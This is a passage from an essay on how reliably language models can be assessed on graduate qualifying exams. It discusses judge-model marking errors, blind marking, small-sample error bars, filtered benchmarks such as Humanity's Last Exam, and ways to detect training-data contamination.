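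Much of the correlation also comes from both markers scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet below the two OpenAI models. For the 16 answers from o1 and o3-mini alone, the correlation falls to about 0.2. Marks this close together would give a low correlation even with a decent judge, so this doesn't prove the marking was bad. But the largest gap between the markers is worrying. On the seventh question, the examiners gave o1 85 and o3-mini 87, while GPT-4o gave them 94.67 and 98.33.

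The study's worked examples suggest how marking can go wrong on weaker answers. The practice answer that got 92 includes a formula for the average of w², given that w is at most θ. The judge called the formula valid, but with μ = 1 and θ = 0.1 it gives 0.096, when w² can't be more than 0.01. The judge took off four points because the main calculation in part (b) was unfinished, and another four for presentation, such as not giving a constant its own name. Kumar and colleagues say they would have given a lower mark because of the unfinished calculation, but they don't mention the wrong formula.

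Another example is a three-part homework problem about a business that reorders stock when it runs low. GPT-4o answered the first part correctly, gave a rough approximation for the second and got the formula in the third wrong. It gave its own answer 74. Kumar and colleagues accept that a harsher marker might have given a lower mark, and one who weighted the three parts equally could reasonably have given less than 60.

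These examples matter most for the homework stage, where GPT-4o was the only marker. The weaker models' averages were in the 70s, which leaves little margin for error if GPT-4o marks mediocre answers too high. The exam marks are more reliable because people gave them.

There is direct evidence that GPT-4o gives bad proofs too many marks. Ma and colleagues had experts mark 435 model-written competition proofs, each out of seven points. Most were weak, and the average mark in each competition was about three or lower. When GPT-4o marked such proofs with a reference solution but no marking scheme, much as it did at Columbia, its marks were 1.89 points too high on average. That would be 27 points out of 100, enough to turn a clear fail into a pass.

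Some of the contrast with Columbia arises because a judge can't over-mark an answer worth 95 by 27 points. The difference between competition proofs and queueing problems may also contribute. But a judge's error depends on how good the answers are, so checking a judge on good answers doesn't show how accurate it is on bad ones.

Some judges are more accurate. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 was off by a little under one point out of seven on average when it was given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and it was no more generous than the experts overall. A marking scheme seems to help because it shows how many points a partial proof earns, which a reference solution doesn't.

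Newer models also have difficulty when they only have to accept or reject a whole proof rather than award points. Kong and colleagues gave models 888 model-written proofs that experts had already checked, and asked whether each was valid. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4 per cent of the valid proofs but also 62 per cent of the flawed ones, so it would pass about 79 per cent of a batch of such proofs if half were valid. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted only 27 per cent of the flawed proofs, but it rejected 21 per cent of the valid ones, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as an error.

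These rates are for difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues had removed proofs that were trivial to judge, and the models had no reference solution. They also counted a proof as incorrect if it had even a small, repairable error.

For their own benchmark, they didn't rely on a general model. They trained a marker on about 2,000 expert verdicts, plus repaired proofs as examples of correct work. The marker sees a reference solution where there is one and reads each proof eight times, and a proof passes only if all eight readings accept it. On 94 proofs that it had not seen in training, it accepted 79.4 per cent of the valid ones and 15 per cent of the invalid ones. If the same rates held for GPT-5.5's proofs of the 45 advanced problems, the share p that was really valid would satisfy

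$$0.794\,p + 0.15\,(1-p) = 0.489$$

which gives p ≈ 0.53. The two kinds of error would nearly cancel out.

These rates can't hold for every model, though. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 2.2 per cent on these problems, which would be very unlikely if the marker accepted 15 per cent of its invalid proofs. The marker probably makes fewer such mistakes on ordinary bad proofs than on the tricky ones in the test. If it accepted no invalid proofs from GPT-5.5, the valid share would be about 62 per cent. So the reported 48.9 per cent may be somewhat too low, but correcting for marking errors of this size would not bring it close to 90.

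In the newest of these studies, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. Two people gave each of the 48 resulting solutions, all flawed or partly flawed, a mark out of seven. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The two people reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without either.

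Having the same judge mark an answer several times doesn't help much. Taking the most common of 16 marks improved agreement by only about 5 per cent over a single mark. This suggests that averaging three marks from GPT-4o, as was done at Columbia, removes some random variation but leaves most of the judge's mistakes.

Ospanov and colleagues did better with a more elaborate method, in which a model argued for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judged how fair those arguments were. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, still short of the human markers. The sample was small, at six problems. Gemini 3 Pro is also no longer Google's strongest model, so today's best models may be closer to human level than these figures suggest. Anyone who wants to use a model to mark a qualifying exam could first test it on old student answers that failed.

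### Hiding the model among the students

Human marks also have problems. In the olympiad study, the two markers gave the same mark only 58 per cent of the time, though they were within a point of each other 85 per cent of the time. Kumar and colleagues report one human mark for each answer and no measure of how closely two examiners would have agreed. Their examiners knew that a model had written every answer, which could have made them harsher if they were looking for machine errors, or kinder if they were impressed that a chatbot could answer the questions at all.

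The usual remedy is blind marking, and *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) shows how to do it properly. In February 2023, Bordt and von Luxburg gave ChatGPT a full undergraduate algorithms exam at the University of Tübingen. They asked it for short, precise answers, copied these by hand onto the same exam sheets the students used, and mixed them in with about 200 student scripts.

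Ten teaching assistants marked the scripts in one room on one day, without knowing about the experiment. Each assistant marked one exercise in every script, so the same person marked ChatGPT's and the students' answers to it. Nobody seems to have noticed the extra script. Some of ChatGPT's answers were strange, as were some of the students'.

ChatGPT scored 20.5 points out of 40, with 20 needed to pass. One of the assistants marking the exam missed a partial mistake that would have lowered the score to exactly 20. When GPT-4 came out, Bordt and von Luxburg tested it on the same exam and gave it 24 points. This marking wasn't blind, and they treat the score as an estimate of what blind marking would have given.

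These scores are now only of historical interest, but the design is still good. It avoids judge models and includes every question on the exam, and the markers hold the model to the same standard as the students that day. It doesn't protect against a wrong solution in the markers' notes, but that mistake would affect the model and the students alike.

Hiding a model's answers among students' scripts would be harder in a doctoral exam. There are far fewer scripts, the professors may know their students' handwriting, and a current model's answers might be recognizable because they are long and polished. A department could reduce some of these problems by typing up all the scripts, mixing in answers from past years and having two examiners mark each one. At Columbia, a faculty committee writes new questions every year, so the department could try this regularly.

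## How much a handful of questions can show

OpenAI's o1 averaged 94.5 on the eight exam questions in the Columbia study. Eight other questions from the same source would probably have given a slightly different average. If the questions are like a random draw from a larger set, the marks give an estimate of how much the average might have differed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a large, unseen "super-population" of possible questions and aims to estimate the model's average score over all of them.

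### Error bars for the Columbia marks

The standard error estimates how much the average would vary from one draw of questions to another. With n questions, marks xᵢ and an average of x̄, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

For o1, the squared differences from the average add up to 166, so the standard error is √(166/56), or 1.72. Kumar and colleagues give 1.61, which comes from dividing by n², where n is the number of questions, instead of by n(n − 1). Using n − 1 corrects for the tendency of a sample of marks to lie closer to its own average than to the average of the whole set it was drawn from. The difference is about 7 per cent with eight questions and would be negligible with hundreds.

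A 95 per cent interval for the average is x̄ ± t × SE. For a test with many questions, t is about 1.96. With eight questions (seven degrees of freedom), t is 2.36, because eight marks give only a rough estimate of how much marks vary.

| Model | Average | Standard error in the study | Standard error with n − 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 94.5 | 1.61 | 1.72 | 90.4 to 98.6 |
| o3-mini | 95.75 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 92.0 to 99.5 |
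| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.63 | 2.66 | 2.84 | 77.9 to 91.3 |

If someone drew eight questions over and over and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true average over the whole set.

So if the questions are like a random draw, sampling error is too small to cast doubt on whether these models could pass this part of the exam. Even the bottom of Claude's interval is almost 18 points above the pass mark of 60.

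Eight questions can also separate models whose scores are far enough apart. Because all three models answered the same questions, the best way to compare them is by their difference on each question, as Miller recommends. On average, o1 is 9.9 points ahead of Claude, with an interval from 2.5 to 17.2. o3-mini leads o1 by only 1.25 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.8, so the study doesn't show which of the two is better.

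### What eight good answers cannot rule out

We can learn little about rare bad answers from an average. None of the models scored below 74 on any question, but we don't know how often o1, for example, would score below 60 on similar questions.

Call that rate p. If the questions are a random draw and failures are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failure in eight questions is (1 − p)⁸. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

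$$(1-p)^8 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

The marks are compatible with o1 failing up to about 31 per cent of such questions. A model that failed one question in ten would still pass eight in a row 43 per cent of the time. Bringing that upper limit below 5 per cent takes 59 questions without a failure, and bringing it below 1 per cent takes 299.

o1 could fail that many questions even though the interval for its average starts at 90, because the interval is calculated from the spread of the eight marks. If the model sometimes fails badly, those marks happen not to include such a failure.

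Even if o1 got zero on 31 per cent of questions, it would probably pass in the long run, because an average of 94.5 on the rest would give it 65 overall. But on an exam with three equally weighted questions, two or more zeros would mean a fail, and at this rate that would happen in about 23 per cent of exams. This is a worst case, since a model whose marks range from 85 to 100 probably doesn't get zero on nearly a third of similar questions. Still, eight questions can't establish that serious errors are rare, which matters to someone who wants to rely on the model's answers without checking them.

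Treating the questions as independent is also generous. Some are variants of well-known problems, such as the newsvendor problem. If the eight questions covered only four topics, and a model had either mastered each topic or not, there would be only four independent observations and the bound would rise to 53 per cent.

The study has 24 marks, but they come from only eight questions, and testing more models on the same questions doesn't make up for having so few. The marks of o1 and o3-mini have a correlation of 0.92 across the eight questions, so the second model adds very little information about which questions are hard.

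Miller gives a formula for adjusting the standard error when questions come in related groups. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times as large as the unadjusted one.

### Methods for small tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines that call for confidence intervals, but there is some disagreement about how to calculate them for a small test.

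Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent marks approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this works for thousands of questions but not for fewer than a few hundred. The problem is easiest to see when answers are simply right or wrong. The usual standard error is then

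$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the share of right answers. If a model gets everything right, this is zero, as though eight correct answers had proved that the model never makes a mistake. On a real test with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found intervals that shrank to nothing and others that went beyond the possible range of scores. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time.

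They recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe but usually wider than necessary. If each Columbia question counts as passed or failed, o1 passed eight out of eight. The 95 per cent intervals for its pass rate then start at 68 per cent with Wilson's method, 66 per cent with the Bayesian one and 63 per cent with Clopper–Pearson. The choice of method matters much less than using one that doesn't return 100 per cent. (The last figure allows for more failures than the bound of 31 per cent because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

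The newest advice, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), compares methods by simulation for tests with 15 to 100 questions. It also favours Wilson's interval for right-or-wrong answers. It strongly advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws repeatedly from the observed marks, because its intervals are usually too narrow. In one of its examples, which compares eight prompts on 20 questions, the top scorer was worse than the best prompt 43 per cent of the time.

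For marks on a fixed scale, Arawjo recommends calculating a t-interval on a stretched scale where the top mark is infinitely far away, then converting the result back. A simple version gives about 89 to 97 for o1, instead of 90 to 99. But Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions, so any interval for the Columbia marks is rough.

### One answer per question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. Miller splits the variance of an average into two parts:

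$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{expected mark}) + \text{average run-to-run variance}}{n}$$

The first part arises because some questions are harder for the model than others, and the second because the model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next.

The Columbia study has one answer per question, so it can't separate a question's difficulty for a model from chance variation between the model's attempts. o1 may have got 85 on the seventh question because it found the question hard, or because that attempt was worse than its usual one. The standard error needs no further correction for this, since the spread of the eight marks already reflects both. But the study can't show how consistent a model is on any one question. A model that got 100 on the fourth question might do so every time, or it might make a serious mistake in one attempt out of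 three.

Repeated answers would fill this gap, but they are a poor substitute for more questions. In one of Miller's examples, where answers are either right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third. Answering four times reduces it by half, and further repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds. Marking the same answer several times doesn't reduce this variation.

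Current models are inconsistent on some tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same task.

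The gap may well be smaller on a written exam, because almost three quarters of the wrong answers were on visual perception, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately started from prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. Still, a model can be less dependable than its excellent average suggests.

Something similar happened on a much larger exam. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) gave four models 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering, once in Persian and once in English. Each model's accuracy was nearly the same in both languages, but each answered between 13.6 and 19.6 per cent of the questions correctly in only one language. These differences may be due partly to language and partly to chance, and one run in each language is not enough to separate the two.

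### Where the questions come from

All these calculations assume that the questions were drawn more or less at random, but the Columbia questions were not. The researchers selected them from one part of the exam given by a single division of one business school. A standard error doesn't include any bias this may have caused, and adding more questions chosen the same way wouldn't remove it.

The Iranian exams show how large such a bias can be. Of the 433 questions, 171 depend on a figure, such as a circuit diagram. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82.8 per cent of the text-only questions correctly but only 53.5 per cent of those with a figure. Testing the model on just the text-only questions, which are easier to work with, would still have left 262 questions and a margin of error of less than five points. But it would have overestimated the model's accuracy on the full exam, 71.3 per cent, by more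 than eleven points.

It is hard to say whether the Columbia selection favoured the models. The researchers chose the topic on which the models had done worst, which worked against the models. Within that topic, they may have preferred questions that had clear solutions or looked interesting, and either preference could have made the set easier or harder than usual. They could have avoided this problem by choosing at random from all the stochastic modelling questions on past exams. Using all of those questions would have been better still, because a claim about those past exams would then have had no sampling error.

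A claim about the field needs more than that. Other departments emphasise other topics, and exams everywhere leave out problems that don't suit the format. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that keeps its arithmetic simple because calculators aren't allowed. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers. Qualifying exam questions likewise need answers that a student can reach by hand in a limited time, and many problems in operations research have no such answer. The Columbia paper gives the example of deciding how closely to match chess players on a website without making anyone wait too long for a game. This sounds simple, but people have to solve it by simulation.

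Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the exam problems are limited to "clean models". When they had models write programs for six simulation problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest of the three on the exam, did best overall and came close to the best known solution on five. On a problem about ordering from two suppliers, o1 mishandled deliveries and unfilled orders and arrived at absurd costs. Six problems are also too few to show that Claude is better at simulation in general, but the result is a reason to doubt that eight exam questions can represent stochastic modelling as a whole, let alone operations research.

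Few tests do much better. Bean and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling to choose their questions. Even a large exam can have few questions on a particular subject. On the Iranian exams, the interval for GPT-5's overall accuracy runs from 76.6 to 83.1 per cent, but each subject has only 19 to 50 questions, so the model's accuracy in each one is uncertain by roughly 10 to 15 points either way.

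### Why a short exam is enough for students

By the same arithmetic, a qualifying exam measures a student poorly. Rice University's exam on stochastic models has three problems. Suppose a student's marks on individual problems typically differ from the student's average by about 15 points. With three problems, t is 4.30, so the 95 per cent interval extends 37 points in each direction. A student who got 70 might have a true average anywhere from 33 to the maximum.

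No sensible department would decide a student's future on a handful of questions alone, and departments have other evidence. At Columbia, students take the exam only after passing all the required courses, so the faculty have already seen a lot of their work. Students also take other papers and later an oral exam, and some of the examiners have taught them for a year or two. The two climate scientists who replaced their department's exam said they could usually predict the result from coursework.

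For most students, the exam is a final check on a judgement the faculty have largely made already. Three problems can be enough to reveal that something is badly wrong. Wrong results are also partly reversible, because a student who fails normally gets a second attempt and one who passes by luck still has to write a dissertation.

o1 also averaged about the same on the homework as on the exam, with a standard error of only 0.48, which makes it less likely that the eight exam marks were a fluke. But the standard error doesn't account for any bias in GPT-4o's marking. Arawjo shows by simulation that statistical tests on a judge model's marks can often find differences that don't exist, even if the judge agrees closely with people.

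People can mark a random sample of the same answers, preferably at least 30 for each model, and use the judge's errors on that sample to correct its other marks. Kumar and colleagues report no such sample for the homework.

When professors draw a conclusion from a student's exam, they rely partly on what they already know about the student. Drawing the same conclusion about a model requires other evidence in place of that knowledge, such as answers to more questions on more subjects.

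### A test made of questions that models fail

Selection can also make models look much worse than they are. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions on more than a hundred subjects. Nearly a thousand contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. They accepted a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

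The contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed to answer about 13,000 questions, which went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields, and 2,500 ended up in the public set. The filter clearly removed many questions, but some attempts may have involved the same question, so these figures don't show that models could answer four fifths of what the experts wrote.

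Filtering out the questions a model can answer drastically lowers its score. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and a model can answer 900 of them. If the organisers remove those 900, the model scores zero on the remaining 100. If they instead filter with a much weaker model that can answer only 100 of the 1,000, that model scores zero on the remaining 900. Both models score zero, although the first could answer nine times as many of the original questions.

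All three models from the Columbia exam also took Humanity's Last Exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1 per cent and o1 scored 8.0 per cent. o3-mini, on its high setting and with text-only questions, scored 13.4 per cent. Someone who knew the results of only one exam might conclude that the models had reached the level of a doctoral student or were nowhere near it, depending on the exam.

The low scores don't justify the first conclusion. Phan and colleagues say the scores are low "partially by design". The questions also cover far more subjects than any PhD does. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another is about identifying the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. A doctoral student in operations research would probably get both wrong, which wouldn't count against their degree.

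Phan and colleagues nevertheless see the scores as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. There was certainly some gap in early 2025, since the contributors could answer questions in their own fields that the models could not. But the filter largely determined how big the gap looked. Measuring it would require questions that experts had chosen without first checking whether models could answer them.

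The scores are above zero mainly because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model gets a question right one time in three, it has a two in three chance of failing it on a single screening attempt. The question then stays in the test, and the model may get it right when it is scored. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small differences between scores near zero.

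Later models have done much better. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) reports that by January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 38.3 per cent and GPT-5 25.3 per cent. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue there that the models have only become better at the kinds of questions the exam contains. They may be right, but improvement on a fixed set of hard questions is still more informative than the low initial scores, which the filter had produced. The developers of AdvancedMathBench also screened out problems that models could reliably prove, so its scores are similarly biased downward.

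A high score on a filtered test would be more impressive than the same score on an ordinary exam, because the filter removes the easy questions. Phan and colleagues think such a score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own.

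## Whether the model has seen the questions before

Messick's sight-reader who already knows the piece has an obvious counterpart among language models. They learn from an enormous amount of text, and some of it may be exam questions with their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. It comes in degrees, which the Columbia practice question about splitting up slow jobs can illustrate:

| What the model has met in training | Example | Does a well-prepared student have it too? |
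|---|---|---|
| The exact question with its solution | The practice question and the published answer | Only by luck or cheating |
| A close variant | The same queue, described as a print shop | Sometimes, from practice questions |
| A standard result | The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula | Yes, examiners expect it |
| Long practice on the same type of question | Thousands of solved queueing problems | Yes, but far fewer problems |

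Students prepare for exams, so it would be odd to object to all preparation by a model. It is reasonable to object only to preparation that helps with the questions on the exam but wouldn't help with others the examiners could just as well have set. Remembering the solution to one question is objectionable by this test because it mostly helps with that question, while knowing the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula is acceptable because it helps with a whole class of queues.

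By this standard, long practice is fair, even in amounts no student could manage, but it can still be too narrow. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" for training aimed at one test without using its actual questions, for example by using made-up questions that resemble them. Like a student who has crammed, the model may then do much worse when the questions change a little.

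Variants of exam questions are the hardest case. A student who has practised a near copy of a question was lucky and would probably be less lucky next year, but a model that has read most of what is online about queues may have seen a variant of next year's question too. Its score would then be a good guide to its performance on the next exam, but a poor guide to its performance on a problem unlike anything published.

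### What secrecy rules out at Columbia

Kumar and colleagues are probably right that keeping past exams private kept the exact questions out of the models' training data. A former student could have posted a question from memory, or a professor could have reused one elsewhere, but this is unlikely to have happened to most of the eight.

Keeping the questions private does much less to prevent a model from having seen variants of them. Two of the topics, the newsvendor problem and the spread of a virus, are standard textbook examples. Only the authors have the questions, so only they could search the web for close variants of each one.

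For the homework stage, the researchers dropped the 104 "classic" problems as a safeguard. This was sensible but rough, since one of the problems they kept was to prove that the largest of n exponential random numbers grows like log n, which is also a textbook result. The filter also probably lowered the models' marks, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did, because the researchers chose which problems to drop partly by whether the models succeeded on them in a quick test. The dropped problems were also fair questions, since students are supposed to know classic theorems.

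The models did better on the private exam than on the homework. If their homework marks had depended heavily on leaked solutions, the models should have done worse on the exam. This is weak evidence against memorised solutions, because the exam questions were less open-ended.

Because the eight questions are secret, outsiders can't judge how hard they are, check the solutions or test a newer model on the same questions. Using the questions also weakens the protection that secrecy gives. The researchers sent the questions to the models through the companies' programming interfaces. This couldn't affect the results, because the tested models had already finished training, but the reliability of a later test with the same questions would depend on what the companies do with the text they receive.

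The test in *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) consists of 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Its design, marking rules and results are public, but the problems and solutions are available only to researchers who agree not to republish them or train models on them. A similar compromise would let outsiders check the Columbia questions, if the division's rules allowed it.

### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

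Keeping questions out of the training data doesn't help if the test itself supplies the answers. In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had solved all 288 questions in a set taken from courses for MIT's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They had drawn the questions at random from a larger collection, leaving out those with images, and planned to share the collection only under an agreement, partly to keep it out of training data.

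The perfect score came from a series of attempts, which GPT-4 marked itself by comparing each answer with the official solution. It first answered each question without help. If an answer got less than full marks, it tried again with the three most similar questions and their answers in its prompt. On questions still short of full marks, it had to reason step by step, then criticise its own answer, then answer as various named experts.

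The claim spread quickly on Twitter, and three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, soon looked at the data. Some of the "similar" questions were so close to the test question that they gave away the answer. The students compared the model to one "who was fed the answers to a test". They also found ten unsolvable questions (Wccftech, 2023), so an honest score could not have exceeded 278 out of 288.

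The repeated attempts are a problem even without the leaked answers, because the model could keep trying until its answer matched the official solution, which a student in an exam can't do. If each attempt were independent and had a 50 per cent chance of success, a model allowed five attempts per question would solve about 97 per cent of the questions.

Chowdhuri and colleagues then tried to repeat the first round, in which GPT-4 was given no examples. In a preliminary count of 96 questions, about 58 per cent of the answers were correct and 32 per cent were incorrect. The rest were either mostly correct or invalid.

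Three MIT professors who had co-authored the paper publicly distanced themselves from it on 24 June, in a statement that ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." They accused their co-author Iddo Drori of posting the paper without the consent of many co-authors and despite knowing it had problems that needed correcting. According to one of the professors, whose account appears in iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), MIT instructors had also not given permission for the use of their course materials.

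Today's models might well solve nearly all the solvable questions. That wouldn't make the 2023 result any better as evidence.

### Exams that anyone can read

The AdvancedMathBench dataset is public, in contrast to the Columbia exam. Kong and colleagues took some of the dataset's problems from exams at universities such as Stanford and Tsinghua. The PHYSICS problems are public too. Other researchers can therefore correct the solutions and test new models on the same problems, but a new model may have trained on them.

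Contamination is a bigger concern for high scores than for low ones, because having seen a question before rarely lowers a model's score. GPT-5.5's modest score on the advanced part of AdvancedMathBench is hard to attribute to memorisation, and the screening probably removed many problems that models had memorised. GPT-6 Astra's much higher score on PHYSICS needs more checking for contamination.

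### Looking for copies in the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the data. Developers can, but the search may miss a lot. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes problems from a mathematics benchmark that appeared in the training data in Chinese. Some also asked for a different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction. These versions shared almost no runs of words with the originals, but training on them still taught the answer. The developers found them by having a model judge the meaning. They also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam, some only as a step in a longer problem.

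Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts the text of a question, since it should predict familiar text better. *DVD* (2026) explains why this often fails for variants of a question. A model that has seen an equation predicts it less well when its letters and numbers are changed, even though the new version is solved the same way.

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has memorized test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each model received some solved examples followed by a test question, and had to keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the correct answers, and reproduced a typing error from one programming test. It recited 34.6 per cent of the main set of GPQA, the graduate-level science test,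 while the other three models recited none of it.

Counting every recited question as wrong lowers ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first place to last. This probably overcorrects, because the model could have solved some of those questions anyway. But the check can also miss contamination, because it ignores paraphrases and a model may have learned from a question that it never recites. It also requires access to a base model.

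### Using questions from after the cutoff

A model can't have trained on an exam that didn't exist when its training data ended. Comparing its scores on exams from before and after that date should therefore reveal any advantage from having seen the questions. *MathArena* (2025) reports that many models scored 10 to 20 per cent higher on the 2024 exam of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than their results on the 2025 exam would suggest.

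Other exams show no such gap. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares models' results on Vietnam's national school exams from June 2026 with their results on the 2025 exams, which had been public for over a year. After adjusting for difficulty using human candidates' marks, it finds no detectable drop across ten subjects. As the paper rightly notes, this null result does not prove that there was no contamination. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also finds no consistent drop on newer exams.

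This check can fail if the new exam paper is easier or harder than the old one, which is why the Vietnamese comparison with human candidates is useful. New questions can also resemble older ones. *MathArena* found versions of some new competition problems already online, though mostly of the easier ones.

An older model's inflated score doesn't mean that its successors lack the ability. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) records that by September 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were getting every answer right on the 2026 AIME, although that exam had already been public for some months.

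### Changing the questions

Researchers can also change an old question and see whether the model still gets it right. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) show why this can work. They trained dozens of small models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test. Ten copies or fewer barely improved the models' scores on the test, but about a hundred raised them sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to nearly zero.

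Long solutions were also harder to recite. When the largest model's words were sampled with more randomness, its accuracy on problems repeated many times in its training data fell by about 45 per cent for short solutions and almost 100 per cent for solutions of around 400 tokens. This is weak evidence that page-long exam answers are not recited from memory. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones gained more from each repetition. They also couldn't do the mathematics to begin with, so they had little chance of learning a method from the solutions.

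A more capable model can learn some of the method from the problems it is trained on. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, made variants of 100 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. They changed the wording and variable names in all 100, and the constants in 37. When they trained a model on the original problems, its accuracy rose from 23 to 80 per cent on the originals and from 12 to 33 per cent on the variants, so most of the gain was specific to the originals.

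They also tested existing models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of the o1 in the Columbia study, did worse on the variants, by 19.6 percentage points according to the paper's summary and 17 per cent according to its results section. Either figure suggests that models of that generation benefited from familiar problems.

A larger experiment with newer models found no such drop. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 436 problems from 13 atmospheric science textbooks. They made 1,730 variants with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording, and had models write programs to compute the answers. No model did significantly worse on either kind of variant. The strongest, GPT-5.5, solved 97.6 per cent of the original problems. It evidently hadn't just memorised the textbook answers,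 which would be wrong for the new numbers.

The model could still have memorised the methods. To test this, Ran and colleagues changed one condition in each problem so that the usual method no longer worked. Depending on the model and its settings, a model solved the original but fell for the altered version in 3 to 36 per cent of cases. In the clearest case, seven of nine combinations of model and settings gave exactly the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

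Changing the conditions is probably the better check for qualifying exams, which often ask for a general formula. In the Columbia practice question, a new value for the cut-off θ would change nothing, because the formula already covers every value. Suppose instead that the system doesn't start a slow job over, but splits up only the work that is left. That work averages 1/μ, so the average service time becomes

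$$E[S] = \frac{1-p}{\mu} + p\left[\frac{C}{\mu} + \frac{1}{2\mu}\right]$$

With an average workload and a cut-off of one minute and ten parts, the correct answer is 0.87 minutes instead of 0.92. A model that repeats a remembered solution would still answer 0.92.

A drop in accuracy on changed questions doesn't prove that a model had seen the originals, because the change may have made them harder. Akimitsu shows that adding an irrelevant passage to the 60 microeconomics problems lowered the accuracy of 38 models by 12.3 percentage points on average, although none of the problems had ever been public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points for two models on 89 modified programming tasks. These drops are about the same size as the one on the microeconomics problems, so on their own they are weak evidence that the models had seen the original tasks.

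### Writing a new exam

The safest course is to have examiners write new questions and test the models on them before they are published. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of the Thai bar exam, three examiners each wrote a question and a reference answer before anyone collected answers from people or models. No model could have seen these questions. The study still treats familiar patterns of legal doctrine as a possible source of contamination, because examiners tend to return to the same points, which human candidates also revise.

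New questions take a lot of expert time to write, so there are usually few of them. Akimitsu's set of 60 problems is a better size. Without the irrelevant passages, the median model answered 58.1 per cent correctly and the best one 83.4 per cent. A current model can evidently do well on graduate-level problems it has never seen, at least in microeconomics.

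## What the pass mark and the human comparison show

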